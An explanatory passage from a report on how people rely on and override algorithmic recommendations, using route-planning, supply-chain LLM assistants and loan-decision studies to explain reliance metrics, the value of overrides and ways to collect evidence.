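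One of the best-documented examples is UPS's route-planning system, ORION, which five of the company's employees describe in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017). ORION minimises the sum of four costs: driving (the driver's time and mileage), waiting for customers who aren't ready, arriving late, and visiting customers much earlier or later in the sequence than usual. UPS also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both are likely to cause accidents.

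A hard constraint is one the solver may never break, such as a fixed order for a group of stops. Promised delivery times in ORION are soft constraints, which the solver may break by adding a penalty to the route's cost. Suppose a van and driver cost 60p a minute. Route A takes 200 minutes and costs £120, with every parcel on time. Route B takes 185 minutes and costs £111, but one parcel is 12 minutes late. If the penalty is £1 for each minute late, B's total is £123 and the tool recommends A. If it is 50p, B's total is £117 and the tool recommends B. A driver who objects to B may disagree with the penalty, which someone at head office chose.

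ORION's first version, which planned routes from delivery windows and map data, failed in field tests. The test team followed its routes by car and concluded after several months that drivers couldn't use them. The routes changed from day to day and took no account of how the van was loaded, so drivers would have had to hunt for parcels. The routes also left deliveries to businesses until late in the day, when those customers expected a driver to collect parcels. Some customers were not where the map placed them.

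UPS had few written rules about what made a good route, so the team spent months building routes by hand to find out. It then used delivery records to limit how far each customer could move from their usual place in the sequence. This let the solver shorten routes without discarding the routine that drivers, loaders and customers depended on. Drivers' complaints about a new tool can therefore reveal missing constraints as well as reluctance to change.

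Some facts will still be missing from the solver's data. Suppose a builders' yard is listed as open from 8 a.m., but its gate stays locked until 9 on Mondays. The solver schedules a stop there at 8.20. A driver who knows about the gate can visit the next few customers first, but this changes every later arrival time and may make another parcel late. Software that recalculates the rest of the route after each change can show the driver whether a parcel will be late. If a dispatcher then corrects the opening time, the driver won't need to override the route next Monday.

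UPS put the cost of building and deploying ORION at $295 million and its cumulative savings by December 2015 at $320 million. It expected to save $300–400 million a year once all 55,000 US drivers used it. A unit in the company's finance department with no stake in the project verified the savings. As part of the programme, UPS also corrected maps, updated work measurements and trained staff, and preparing each route took an average of six days. UPS monitored its depots before, during and after the change, but this cannot separate the algorithm's effect from that of the other improvements. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers can do better than ORION, partly because its data are incomplete and partly because people notice things the software misses. UPS still required drivers to follow the routes after training, so they had less freedom to override them than the word "recommendation"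 suggests.

Evidence on newer routing systems is harder to find. UPS's later press release *Proof Over Promises* describes a network with AI "embedded across planning, routing and execution", but this is the company's own description, not a measurement of shorter routes.

### Packing

A packing tool usually recommends the smallest box, or the fewest boxes, that will hold an order. It needs the dimensions and weight of each item, the boxes available and the ways each item may be turned. Volume alone isn't enough, because a long, thin item can have a small volume and still not fit.

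Suppose an order includes a 45 cm umbrella and the warehouse has a box measuring 40 × 30 × 20 cm. A solver that only places items parallel to the sides will reject the box and recommend a larger one. But a packer can lay the umbrella diagonally across the bottom, which measures 50 cm from corner to corner. The solver may also recommend a box that is too small, with no room for padding, if the product record doesn't mark a vase as fragile. In both cases the packer is right to override the tool.

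### Asking a solver questions in words

Planners often can't tell why a solver chose a particular plan. Traditionally, they ask the engineers who built the solver, which can take days. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that lets planners ask such questions directly. The software sends the planner's question to an LLM, along with a few sample questions and answers. The LLM writes code that makes a small change to the existing mathematical model, the solver runs the changed model, and the LLM turns the result into a written answer.

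For example, suppose a retailer needs 100 pallets. Factory G can supply 60 at £9 each, and the other 40 come from factory F at £12 each, for a total of £1,020. The planner asks what it would cost to supply this retailer only from F. The LLM adds a constraint that sets shipments from G to the retailer to zero. The solver finds that all 100 pallets would cost £12 each, or £1,200 in total, and the planner reads that the change would add £180.

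| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The planner asks | The question has one clear meaning | The planner means this week, and the LLM changes the whole year |
| The LLM writes the code | It stops shipments from G to this retailer | It closes G altogether |
| The solver runs | It finds the cheapest plan that the model allows | The model leaves out a limit on F's loading bay |
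| The LLM explains the result | It reports the extra £180 | It leaves out that F delivers two days later |

If G also sends 50 pallets to another retailer at the same price, closing it would add another £150, and the planner would read that the change costs £330. The solver's arithmetic would be correct, and the wording would not reveal the mistake. A planner can catch this error only if the answer also states the change in plain terms, such as "factory G closed for all customers".

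Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a planner who asks whether the company can use a factory "better", which could mean more cheaply, at higher volume or more evenly. They suggest training users to ask precise questions or having the LLM ask for clarification. They also report that LLMs can build models of simple supply chains from scratch but cannot yet do so reliably for complex industrial ones, and that tools for checking a complete model are lacking.

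Even a model written by a specialist needs checking. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a US retailer move stock between its distribution centres. A solver balances the benefit of safety stock against the cost of shortages and shipments, and an LLM adapts the explanation to the reader, showing analysts single items and executives regional totals. In the published formula, each centre's stock rises by what it receives but does not fall by what it sends to other centres, so a solver using it could plan to ship the same cartons twice. The omission may exist only in the printed version, but a fluent summary for executives would not reveal it.

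Some tools let the LLM choose the order itself instead of using a solver. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) compared this approach with one in which an LLM collects facts such as delivery times and costs in a table that shows what is still missing, a conventional algorithm computes the order policy, and an LLM explains it. Costs were 32.1 per cent lower with this arrangement than when GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made the decisions. Giving GPT-4o the correct facts did not significantly improve its results, so its weakness was in calculating orders rather than in gathering facts. The "managers" in the test were simulated by another LLM, which the researchers had trained on real dialogues to be vague and inconsistent.

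Newer models may need less help with the calculation. On the simulated problems that Baek and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Flash alone did better than a simple ordering formula, though it did best when it could revise the formula's recommendation. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that LLM agents outperformed human teams under identical conditions, but only with a suitable model, guardrails, shared data and careful prompts. *SabreAgent* (2026) uses LLMs to develop the ordering policy before it goes into use. According to the paper, information about the test problems influenced development, so its score does not come from a fully independent test.

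### Two deployments

Microsoft plans the supply of servers to its data centres with an assistant described by Simchi-Levi and colleagues. A solver chooses the supplier, the delivery date and the position of each group of servers in the building, and minimises shipping and delay costs within limits such as capacity and compatibility. Planners can ask the assistant how much more it would cost to deliver a week earlier or close a warehouse for a week. A separate tool compares successive versions of the demand plan and emails planners a list of changes, with the reasons and any likely errors. According to Microsoft, the tool does in minutes what used to take planners about a week.

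The assistant ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and was about 90 per cent accurate, so a planner who asked 20 questions a week could expect about two wrong answers. Microsoft at first limited the assistant to the most common types of question, which makes errors easier to monitor. The company estimates that the assistant cut the time planners spent investigating supply decisions by about 23 per cent. Three of the four people who reported these results work at Microsoft, and they describe no comparison with planners who lacked the assistant.

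The Chinese online retailer JD.com has deployed an assistant that prepares sales and stock plans. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for the computer department's November sales plan. The assistant retrieves the department's standard procedure, divides the work into tasks, writes database queries and analysis code, and revises its task list after each result. It then recommends a sales target of 120 million yuan, up 15 per cent, and a 150 per cent increase in the holiday promotion budget.

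The illustration also shows that a written plan can contain claims its data don't support. The query covers the last 730 days, which include only two Novembers, but the analysis describes stable November growth over "the past several years". None of the steps shown calculates how much a larger promotion budget would raise sales. A manager who read only the final recommendation would have no reason to question the 15 per cent.

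JD.com reportedly cut weekly data processing and analysis time by 40 per cent, increased the share of plans that came within 5 per cent of the outcome by 22 per cent, and raised the rate at which stock was available to fill orders by 2–3 per cent. The 22 per cent could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, so if half of all plans were that accurate before, the new share could be 61 or 72 per cent. Five of the eight researchers work for JD.com, and the team does not name the LLM. It also does not describe a control group, so a calmer season or better data could account for part of the improvement.

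There is little independent evidence on such deployments. Microsoft and JD.com give their own figures, but neither reports how often planners changed or rejected the assistant's proposals, or whether planners caught its wrong answers.

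## Measuring reliance and the value of overrides

Microsoft and JD.com have not published how often planners rejected their assistants' proposals, and that figure alone would not show whether the planners relied on the assistants well. The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, is the easiest figure to take from a log, but it can look good even when a person makes the results worse.

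### One thousand loan files

Suppose a loan officer decides 1,000 applications on her own, then sees the tool's recommendation to grant or refuse each one and makes a final decision. Suppose also that the bank can find out which decisions were right, based on whether each applicant repaid the loan or would have repaid it. Real banks don't know this for every application.

| First judgement and recommendation | Files | What the officer then does | Right in the end |
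|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | Keeps her decision | 650 |
| Both wrong | 60 | Keeps her decision | 0 |
| Tool right, officer wrong | 200 | Switches in 140, keeps her own in 60 | 140 |
| Tool wrong, officer right | 90 | Holds firm in 45, switches in 45 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 835 |

The officer alone is right on 740 files (650 + 90), or 74 per cent, and the tool alone on 850 (650 + 200), or 85 per cent. Together they are right on 83.5 per cent. Someone who always chose the right answer when the two differed would be right on 940 files (650 + 200 + 90), or 94 per cent.

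Her final decision matches the recommendation in 650 + 60 + 140 + 45 = 895 files, an agreement rate of 89.5 per cent. The other 105 are overrides, of which 45 are right and 60 wrong. A manager who compares her final decisions with her unaided work will conclude that the tool is a success, since it added 9.5 percentage points to her accuracy. Comparing them with the tool's recommendations instead shows that her overrides caused a net loss of 15 right decisions. The agreement rate supports neither conclusion, because it includes 710 files in which the tool changed nothing and counts the 45 files in which she abandoned a right answer the same way as the 140 in which she corrected a wrong one.

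A difference of 15 files could also be luck. If her overrides were no better or worse than a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 60 would occur about one time in six.

### Switching and holding firm

Only the 290 files in which officer and tool first disagreed can show how she relies on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use these files alone:

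relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the tool was right and the person wrong = 140 / 200 = 70%

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the tool wrong = 45 / 90 = 50%

A perfect score is 100 per cent on both. The officer under-relies in 30 per cent of the cases where the tool could have corrected her, and over-relies in half of the cases where she could have corrected the tool.

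Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. When the advice came without explanations, participants corrected a wrong answer after right advice in only 30 per cent of cases, but kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 72 per cent. They were slightly less accurate with advice (53.9 per cent) than without it (55.5 per cent). The researchers had picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, although the classifier was normally right 86 per cent of the time, so these percentages don't predict how people would treat a tool that is usually right.

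Published figures for over-reliance are not always comparable, because researchers count it in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used an older method, which counts every accepted wrong recommendation as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing it. By that method, the loan officer accepts 60 + 45 = 105 of the tool's 150 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 70 per cent instead of 50. The older method suits an auditor who wants to know how many of the tool's errors get through. Schemmer and colleagues' measure is better for judging how the tool changed the officer's decisions, because it excludes the 60 files she would have got wrong anyway.

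Combining the two measures into one score is also risky, because when a tool is mostly right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the score. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance. Participants followed correct advice more often (74.6 per cent of cases with explanations, 69.9 without), but they did not get better at rejecting wrong advice (37.7 per cent with explanations, 40.0 without, a difference small enough to be chance). The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

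### Numbers and drafts

A forecast of 120 cartons is rarely exactly right, so for quantities researchers measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a planner first expects to sell 90 cartons, sees the tool's forecast of 120 and settles on 105, the weight is 15 / 30 = 0.5. A planner who ignores the tool has a weight of 0, and one who adopts its figure has a weight of 1. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it exaggerates small changes when the two are close. A planner who goes from 118 to 126 after seeing a forecast of 120 has a weight of 4, although the estimate changed by only eight cartons. Averages can also mislead, because someone who copies the tool half the time and ignores it the other half has the same average weight, 0.5, as someone who always moves halfway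 to its figure.

The best weight depends on how accurate each forecast is. Suppose both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 20 cartons for the planner and 10 for the tool. The best fixed weight on the tool is then 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8, and the combined forecast's errors have a standard deviation of about 8.9 cartons, compared with 10 for the tool alone. A planner who always copied the tool would miss that gain. In practice both forecasts draw on the same past sales, so their errors are correlated and the gain is smaller. A fixed weight also works poorly for a planner with private information, who should move away from the tool in the week of the school sports day and stay close to it otherwise.

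Written proposals are harder still to score because an LLM's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. One workable approach for a drafted credit proposal is to treat each checkable figure as a separate recommendation. If four of the 20 figures are wrong and the approver corrects two, she has caught half the errors, whatever she thinks of the draft as a whole. This approach doesn't assess the proposal's argument, which may matter more to the decision than any one figure.

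### Following too often or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues also calculate how much loss each kind of fault causes. They start with the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the tool's answer, which for the loan officer is (140 + 45) / 290, or 64 per cent. The ideal share is 200 / 290, or 69 per cent, so she overrides the tool slightly too often.

To price that fault, imagine an officer who can always tell who is right but may follow the tool in only 185 of the 290 files. She follows it in 185 of the 200 files where it is right and overrides it in all 90 where it is wrong, and the limit forces her into 15 mistaken overrides. She gets 650 + 185 + 90 = 925 files right, or 92.5 per cent. The real officer falls 10.5 percentage points short of the ideal 94. Of these, 1.5 points come from following the tool too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other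 9 come from following and overriding it in the wrong files, which they call discrimination loss. (They then divide both by the most that person and tool could gain over the better of the two alone, here 94 − 85 = 9 points, so that results from different tasks can share a scale.)

The ideal of 94 per cent is too high because it assumes that something in every file reveals the right answer. Suppose the only useful clue is whether the payslips are complete. They are incomplete in 80 of the 290 disputed files, and the tool is wrong in 60 of those 80 and in 30 of the other 210. The best rule is to override the tool when payslips are incomplete and follow it otherwise, which gives 650 + 60 + 180 = 890 right decisions, or 89 per cent. The officer falls 5.5 points short of this standard, about 1.8 from overriding too often and 3.7 from overriding the wrong files. Guo and colleagues address this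 problem with two estimates. For the upper one, they treat every case as distinguishable. For the lower one, they group similar cases and check whether the person or the tool did better in each group.

They applied the method to three published experiments, and in two of them it changed what the results seemed to mean. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from the US law school admission test. People with advice did better than either people or AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and the original paper suggested that over-reliance might be the reason. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. The other experiment, by Lai and Tan, used the same kind of fake hotel reviews as Schemmer and colleagues.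 The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational chooser would have gained almost nothing by considering the participants' judgements as well. No interface could have made human judgement useful in that task, and a bank should check for the same situation before it blames its officers for adding nothing.

### When an override pays

So far every right or wrong decision has counted the same. Let q be the chance that an override is right, G the gain if it is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. Overriding is worthwhile on average if

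q × G > (1 − q) × L

which rearranges to

q > L / (G + L)

If gain and loss are equal, an override must be right more than half the time to be worth making, and the officer was right in only 45 out of 105 cases, or 43 per cent. The same rule gives the threshold of about 42 per cent for the extra promotion cartons, where the loss L was about £11.70 and the gain G about £16.20. A change can therefore be worth making even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. If working out the change takes £2 of the planner's time, the threshold rises to (11.7 + 2) / 27.9, or 49 per cent.

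For loans, how often an officer must be right when she overrides the tool depends on the direction of the override. With the earlier figures, the bank earns £600 on a repaid loan and loses £5,400 on a default. If she grants a loan that the tool would refuse, she needs to be right more than 90 per cent of the time for the bank to gain on average. If she refuses a loan that the tool would grant, she may save the bank £5,400 and risks only £600 of lost profit, so she needs to be right just over 10 per cent of the time. Suppose her 105 overrides divide as follows.

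| Override | Number | Right | Needed to break even | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "refuse" to "grant" | 50 | 30 (60%) | 90% | −£90,000 |
| From "grant" to "refuse" | 55 | 15 (27%) | 10% | +£57,000 |

Her overrides are right more than twice as often when she approves an application as when she refuses one, but the approvals lose money and the refusals make money. Ranking her overrides by accuracy would therefore favor the ones that lose money. However, 40 of her 55 refusals went to people who would have repaid, and the profit column leaves out the harm to those applicants. A bank that includes this harm in L will set a higher threshold for refusals.

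The threshold also applies to each override separately. A group of overrides can lose money on average and still include some that are well worth making, such as rescues where the applicant has proof that a recorded default belongs to someone else. A manager who bans all rescues because of the −£90,000 would also block the worthwhile ones.

### What live records hide

Banks and retailers rarely have a table like the one for the 1,000 loan files, because their systems log the recommendation and the final decision but not what the person would have decided alone. A second officer who never looks at the tool could therefore produce the same log as the first. She and the tool might both be right on 790 files and both wrong on 105, while the tool alone is right on 60 and she alone is right on 45. Her log would then show 895 agreements and 105 overrides, 45 of them right, and a final accuracy of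 83.5 per cent. The first officer gained 9.5 points from the tool and the second gained nothing, but no analysis of these logs could show that difference.

Some outcomes are also unknown. Of the first officer's 105 overrides, the bank can check only the 50 that ended in a loan, so it would record a loss of £90,000 but not the £57,000 that her refusals saved. Stores have a milder form of this problem when a planner cuts an order and the shelf runs empty.

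De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, argue that such gaps can stop people from ever learning whether a tool is better than they are. Their mathematical model follows someone who supervises a machine through a long series of similar decisions and revises her opinion of it as results come in. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts, just as a doctor learns whether a biopsy was needed only by performing it. Under some conditions she never makes up her mind, and keeps following the machine in some cases and overruling it in others. Under other conditions she may wrongly become convinced that the machine is better than she is.

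A lender finds out whether an applicant will repay only by granting the loan. An officer who doubts the tool's approvals and refuses those applicants never sees the repayments that might have changed her mind. If she trusts its refusals, she never learns which of those applicants would have repaid. More years of data don't solve this, because the same habits determine which outcomes are recorded. The argument rests on a model and doesn't show how often real firms get stuck this way, but it explains why a bank with millions of files may still be unable to tell whether its officers improve on the tool's decisions.

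### Collecting the missing evidence

The bank can ask officers to record their own decision on a random sample of files before they see the recommendation. It can then calculate both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, at least where the outcome or an expert review later shows who was right. This is now the standard research design, used in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The bank needs a larger sample than it might expect. In the loan example, the officer is initially right and the recommendation wrong in only 90 of 1,000 files, so a sample of 100 would contain about nine files that test whether officers keep a correct decision against wrong advice.

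Writing down a first answer may also change what people do next, by making them think harder or by making them reluctant to back down. Fogliato and colleagues tested this online by asking participants to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's estimate from the start and others only after making their own. The study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, though Guo and colleagues' reanalysis casts some doubt on how similar they were.

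A first judgement is not fully independent either, once someone has used the tool for a while. In the disease-classification experiment in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, the researchers noticed that repeated use of the tool could influence people's judgement of a new case before they saw its advice. An officer who has used a scoring model for two years may have learned to judge cases the way it scores them, mistakes included, and will then agree with it even before seeing its score.

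The same sample can show whether officers are losing their own skill. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people regularly with the AI switched off and measuring how fast their unaided performance changes. If the officer's accuracy without the tool falls from 74 to 71 per cent in a year, her rate is −3 points a year, even if her results with the tool are steady. So far they have tried the measure only in a computer simulation.

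**Random assignment.** To find out whether the tool improves decisions, the bank can show its recommendation for some files, chosen at random, and withhold it for the rest. Any difference in results is then unlikely to come from easier applicants or a better economy, as it could in most of the company figures quoted earlier. If every outcome were visible, about 290 files in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 74 to 83.5 per cent. Detecting the much smaller gap between officer and tool together (83.5) and the tool alone (85) would take more than 9,000 in each group. This is one reason to doubt claims from small pilots that human review adds or subtracts a little accuracy.

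A bank can also obtain some of the missing loan outcomes by granting a few loans at random to applicants it would normally refuse. At a 12 per cent chance of default, each such loan loses £120 on average, so 200 of them would cost about £24,000 and let the bank estimate the group's true default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. For applicants at 40 per cent, the expected loss is £1,800 each, and the bank would be lending to many people who can't repay, which harms them too. The method is therefore useful mainly for applicants near the cut-off. A cheaper method is available where files are assigned to officers at random and some officers are more lenient than others. The extra loans that lenient officers grant show how often people repay when a stricter officer would have refused them.

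**Planted errors.** Neither method yields much evidence on rare, serious mistakes. To test for those, an organisation can deliberately insert wrong recommendations and count how many its reviewers catch. A bank, for example, might take a closed file in which the payslips stop three months before the application, attach the recommendation "grant", and place it in the queue. Closed or invented files put no real applicant at risk. If the bank alters the recommendation on a live file instead, somebody has to intercept the decision before it takes effect.

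The results are easy to overinterpret. If an officer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. With 50 out of 100, the range is about 40 to 60 per cent. Planted errors must resemble the tool's real mistakes, since anyone would catch an absurd recommendation. Planting errors too often also distorts the results. Half of the advice in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was wrong, and a reviewer who met errors that often at work would soon become more watchful than usual. An officer who rejects every recommendation catches every planted error, so the catch rate is informative only alongside the number of correct recommendations she overrode.

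The choice of method depends on what the organisation wants to know. A bank deciding whether to keep the tool needs random assignment. If it wants to know why officers with the tool do worse than the tool alone, it needs the judgements they made before seeing the tool's recommendation. A supermarket can test its planners faster than a bank can test its loan officers, because it sees most outcomes within days.

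### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

The loan officer did better with the tool than alone, but worse than the tool alone, which is also the average result in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

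This second comparison is a hard test because its choice of winner is based on the results, whereas a bank has to choose between its officers and its tool beforehand. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular tool.

The effect of combining people with AI depends largely on which performs better alone. Where the AI outperformed people, adding people lowered performance (g = −0.54), and where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). In one study, for example, the AI was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at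 a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice, which is the ability that discrimination loss measures. People who score 55 per cent on a yes-or-no question, hardly better than guessing, may also have little knowledge to add.

The type of task mattered too. When the task was to choose between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a loan, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Drafting a credit proposal is closer to creative tasks than to the final vote on the loan, so an assistant might help with the draft without improving the decision.

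Most of those experiments used AI that predates current LLMs. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating successor from the same research group, found much the same pattern in a far larger collection. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those results also allowed a comparison with AI alone, so more than nine in ten cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI. In those 171, the combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals of the two reviews overlap, so they don't establish that the shortfall has grown.

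Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments understate how well people can work with AI. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that a typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever was better alone (g = 0.12), compared with −0.17 in the rest, though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without), but only 24 results combined explanations with feedback. No study varied feedback alone, so the difference may have other causes.

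If Berger and colleagues are right, the poor average result should apply more to lending than to ordering, because loan officers get feedback much later than planners, if at all.

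## How far bank staff, analysts and investors follow recommendations

Lending offers unusually good field evidence on reliance, because a lender can compare the tool's recommendation with the terms its staff finally set, and each loan eventually makes a profit or a loss. Staff often depart from recommendations. Whether this increases the lender's profit depends largely on what staff know that the tool doesn't, and on what they personally gain from approving a loan.

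### How often lenders depart from the tool

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province. Its staff decided every loan until 2020, and software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought back loan officers and gave them the final say. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so the software could no longer offset high risk with high rates. Competition was also pushing the company towards a wider range of customers, whom it expected to be harder to judge from data alone.

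The tool uses gradient boosting and more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the decision.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers granted in 2024. The tool had recommended refusing 60.9 per cent of them. The override rate across all applications is unknown, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on applicants it refuses. If officers and the tool had agreed to refuse one other application for every loan granted, the rate would be about 30 per cent. Officers rarely override the tool in the other direction, by refusing an applicant it would accept. They also gave borrowers easier terms than the tool proposed. The average credit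 line was 161,846 yuan instead of 126,947, the average interest rate was 14.5 per cent instead of 18.2, and the average term was 25 months instead of 17.

When a tool recommends an amount, people can depart from it by a little or a lot. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 firms that sell goods on credit. The firms use Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit. The firms make the final decision, although many restrict how far their credit staff may depart from the platform's figure. Still, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by 62 per cent on average. Some of that gap may not reflect disagreement, because a customer who orders little will also owe less than the limit.

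At the end of November 2018, the platform gave half of the firms, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering each customer's limit. It encouraged them by email, webinar and banner to use the slider when they had private information. Over the next three months, departures from the recommended limits grew by 18 per cent more in these firms than in the others. Total lending did not change noticeably. The firms made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which moved credit towards customers with lower scores. The platform didn't save the slider positions, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. The result reflects both the slider and the encouragement to use it.

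### Whether the departures pay

How staff perform without recommendations is a useful baseline. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) measures this at a large US car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. For a time, the lender randomly assigned each application to be decided either by the software or by a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. The software's loans were 10.2 per cent more profitable than the underwriters' and 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, and their interest rates were 0.44 points higher.

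No one could override a decision in this experiment, so it measures how well people and software perform separately, not how far people rely on advice. The profit gap comes partly from better selection of borrowers and partly from higher prices, which borrowers would not consider an improvement. Most of the loans were too recent for the researchers to follow over their full term, though the gap was similar among the older ones.

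The Chinese loan officers, who saw a recommendation and then made the final decision, seem to have improved on their tool. Chen and colleagues estimate an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 if the company had followed the tool. Profit was about 9 per cent higher, but credit lines were 27 per cent larger, and most of the gain came from lending more. The officers added an average of only 209 yuan of profit for every 100,000 yuan lent, and they reduced the profit on 43 per cent of loans.

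Even this small gain rests on an assumption that favours the officers. To estimate what the tool would have earned, the researchers assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default under its recommendations. If an officer lends to someone the tool would have refused, and the borrower defaults, the calculation counts part of the loss against the tool. Few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the sum they had borrowed, so the assumption may matter little.

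The low losses may also explain why so many overrides of a refusal could be profitable. In the earlier example, where defaults were costly, an officer who granted loans against the tool's advice had to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to make money. The Chinese company recovers most overdue debts, if necessary by contacting the borrower's relatives or going to court. It therefore loses much less on each default, and its officers can be wrong far more often and still make money. A lender that can't collect debts in this way is unlikely to get the same result.

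Costello and colleagues report that customers' later payments and credit scores improved more at firms with the slider than at those without it. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, notes that larger sales orders also followed. But the experiment was short, and one of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board. The control group could also depart from the recommendations, so the experiment tested the effect of giving people more discretion, not how people compare with a model alone.

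A further field experiment suggests that a few well-chosen overrides can improve on an algorithm's decisions. In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes loan evaluators who worked with a highly accurate algorithm. Evaluators and algorithm together did better than either alone because the evaluators corrected a small number of its mistakes. Together, they turned away fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who would default. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse. Lu does not give the override rate or the size of the gain in the interview, so his result is hard to compare with the others.

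### Why discretion helped in some cases and hurt in others

The company requires officers to write down their reasons, so Chen and colleagues could look for the sources of gains and losses. The table shows their estimates, converted into yuan per 100,000 lent. Each figure compares the officers' contribution to profit on loans of that kind with their contribution on other loans.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution (yuan per 100,000 lent) |
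|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +370 |
| Comment discusses the business's prospects | 14% | +220 |
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | 13% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| A customer or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 13% | −600 |
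| Officer was behind the usual number of approvals that day | 41% | −700 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for documents the tool had already processed | 18% | −480 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | 26% | −230 |
| Officer decided just before or after a public holiday | 5% | −380 |

The first five rows concern private information, which the lending literature calls soft information when it is hard to put into numbers. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of work on the family home, and that the work was now finished. A model receives only the debt figures, while an officer can ask why they rose.

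Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern. Firms with the slider made some of their largest changes for customers about whom little was publicly known. Compared with firms without the slider, they saw better payments only from private companies that had neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The neural network dates from 2017, and people might have less to add to a current model with more sources of data.

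The evaluators in Lu's experiment did best when they overrode the algorithm because the factors behind its recommendation contradicted one another. This didn't require outside knowledge, but they could notice the contradictions only if the screen showed those factors.

**Conflicts of interest.** An officer who knows more than the tool may still override it for reasons other than the lender's profit. When officer and borrower came from the same province, the officer's contribution fell by about 1,000 yuan per 100,000 lent, nearly five times the average gain from having officers. If favouritism explains the drop, the loss it caused was larger than any benefit from what the officer knew about the borrower through their shared background.

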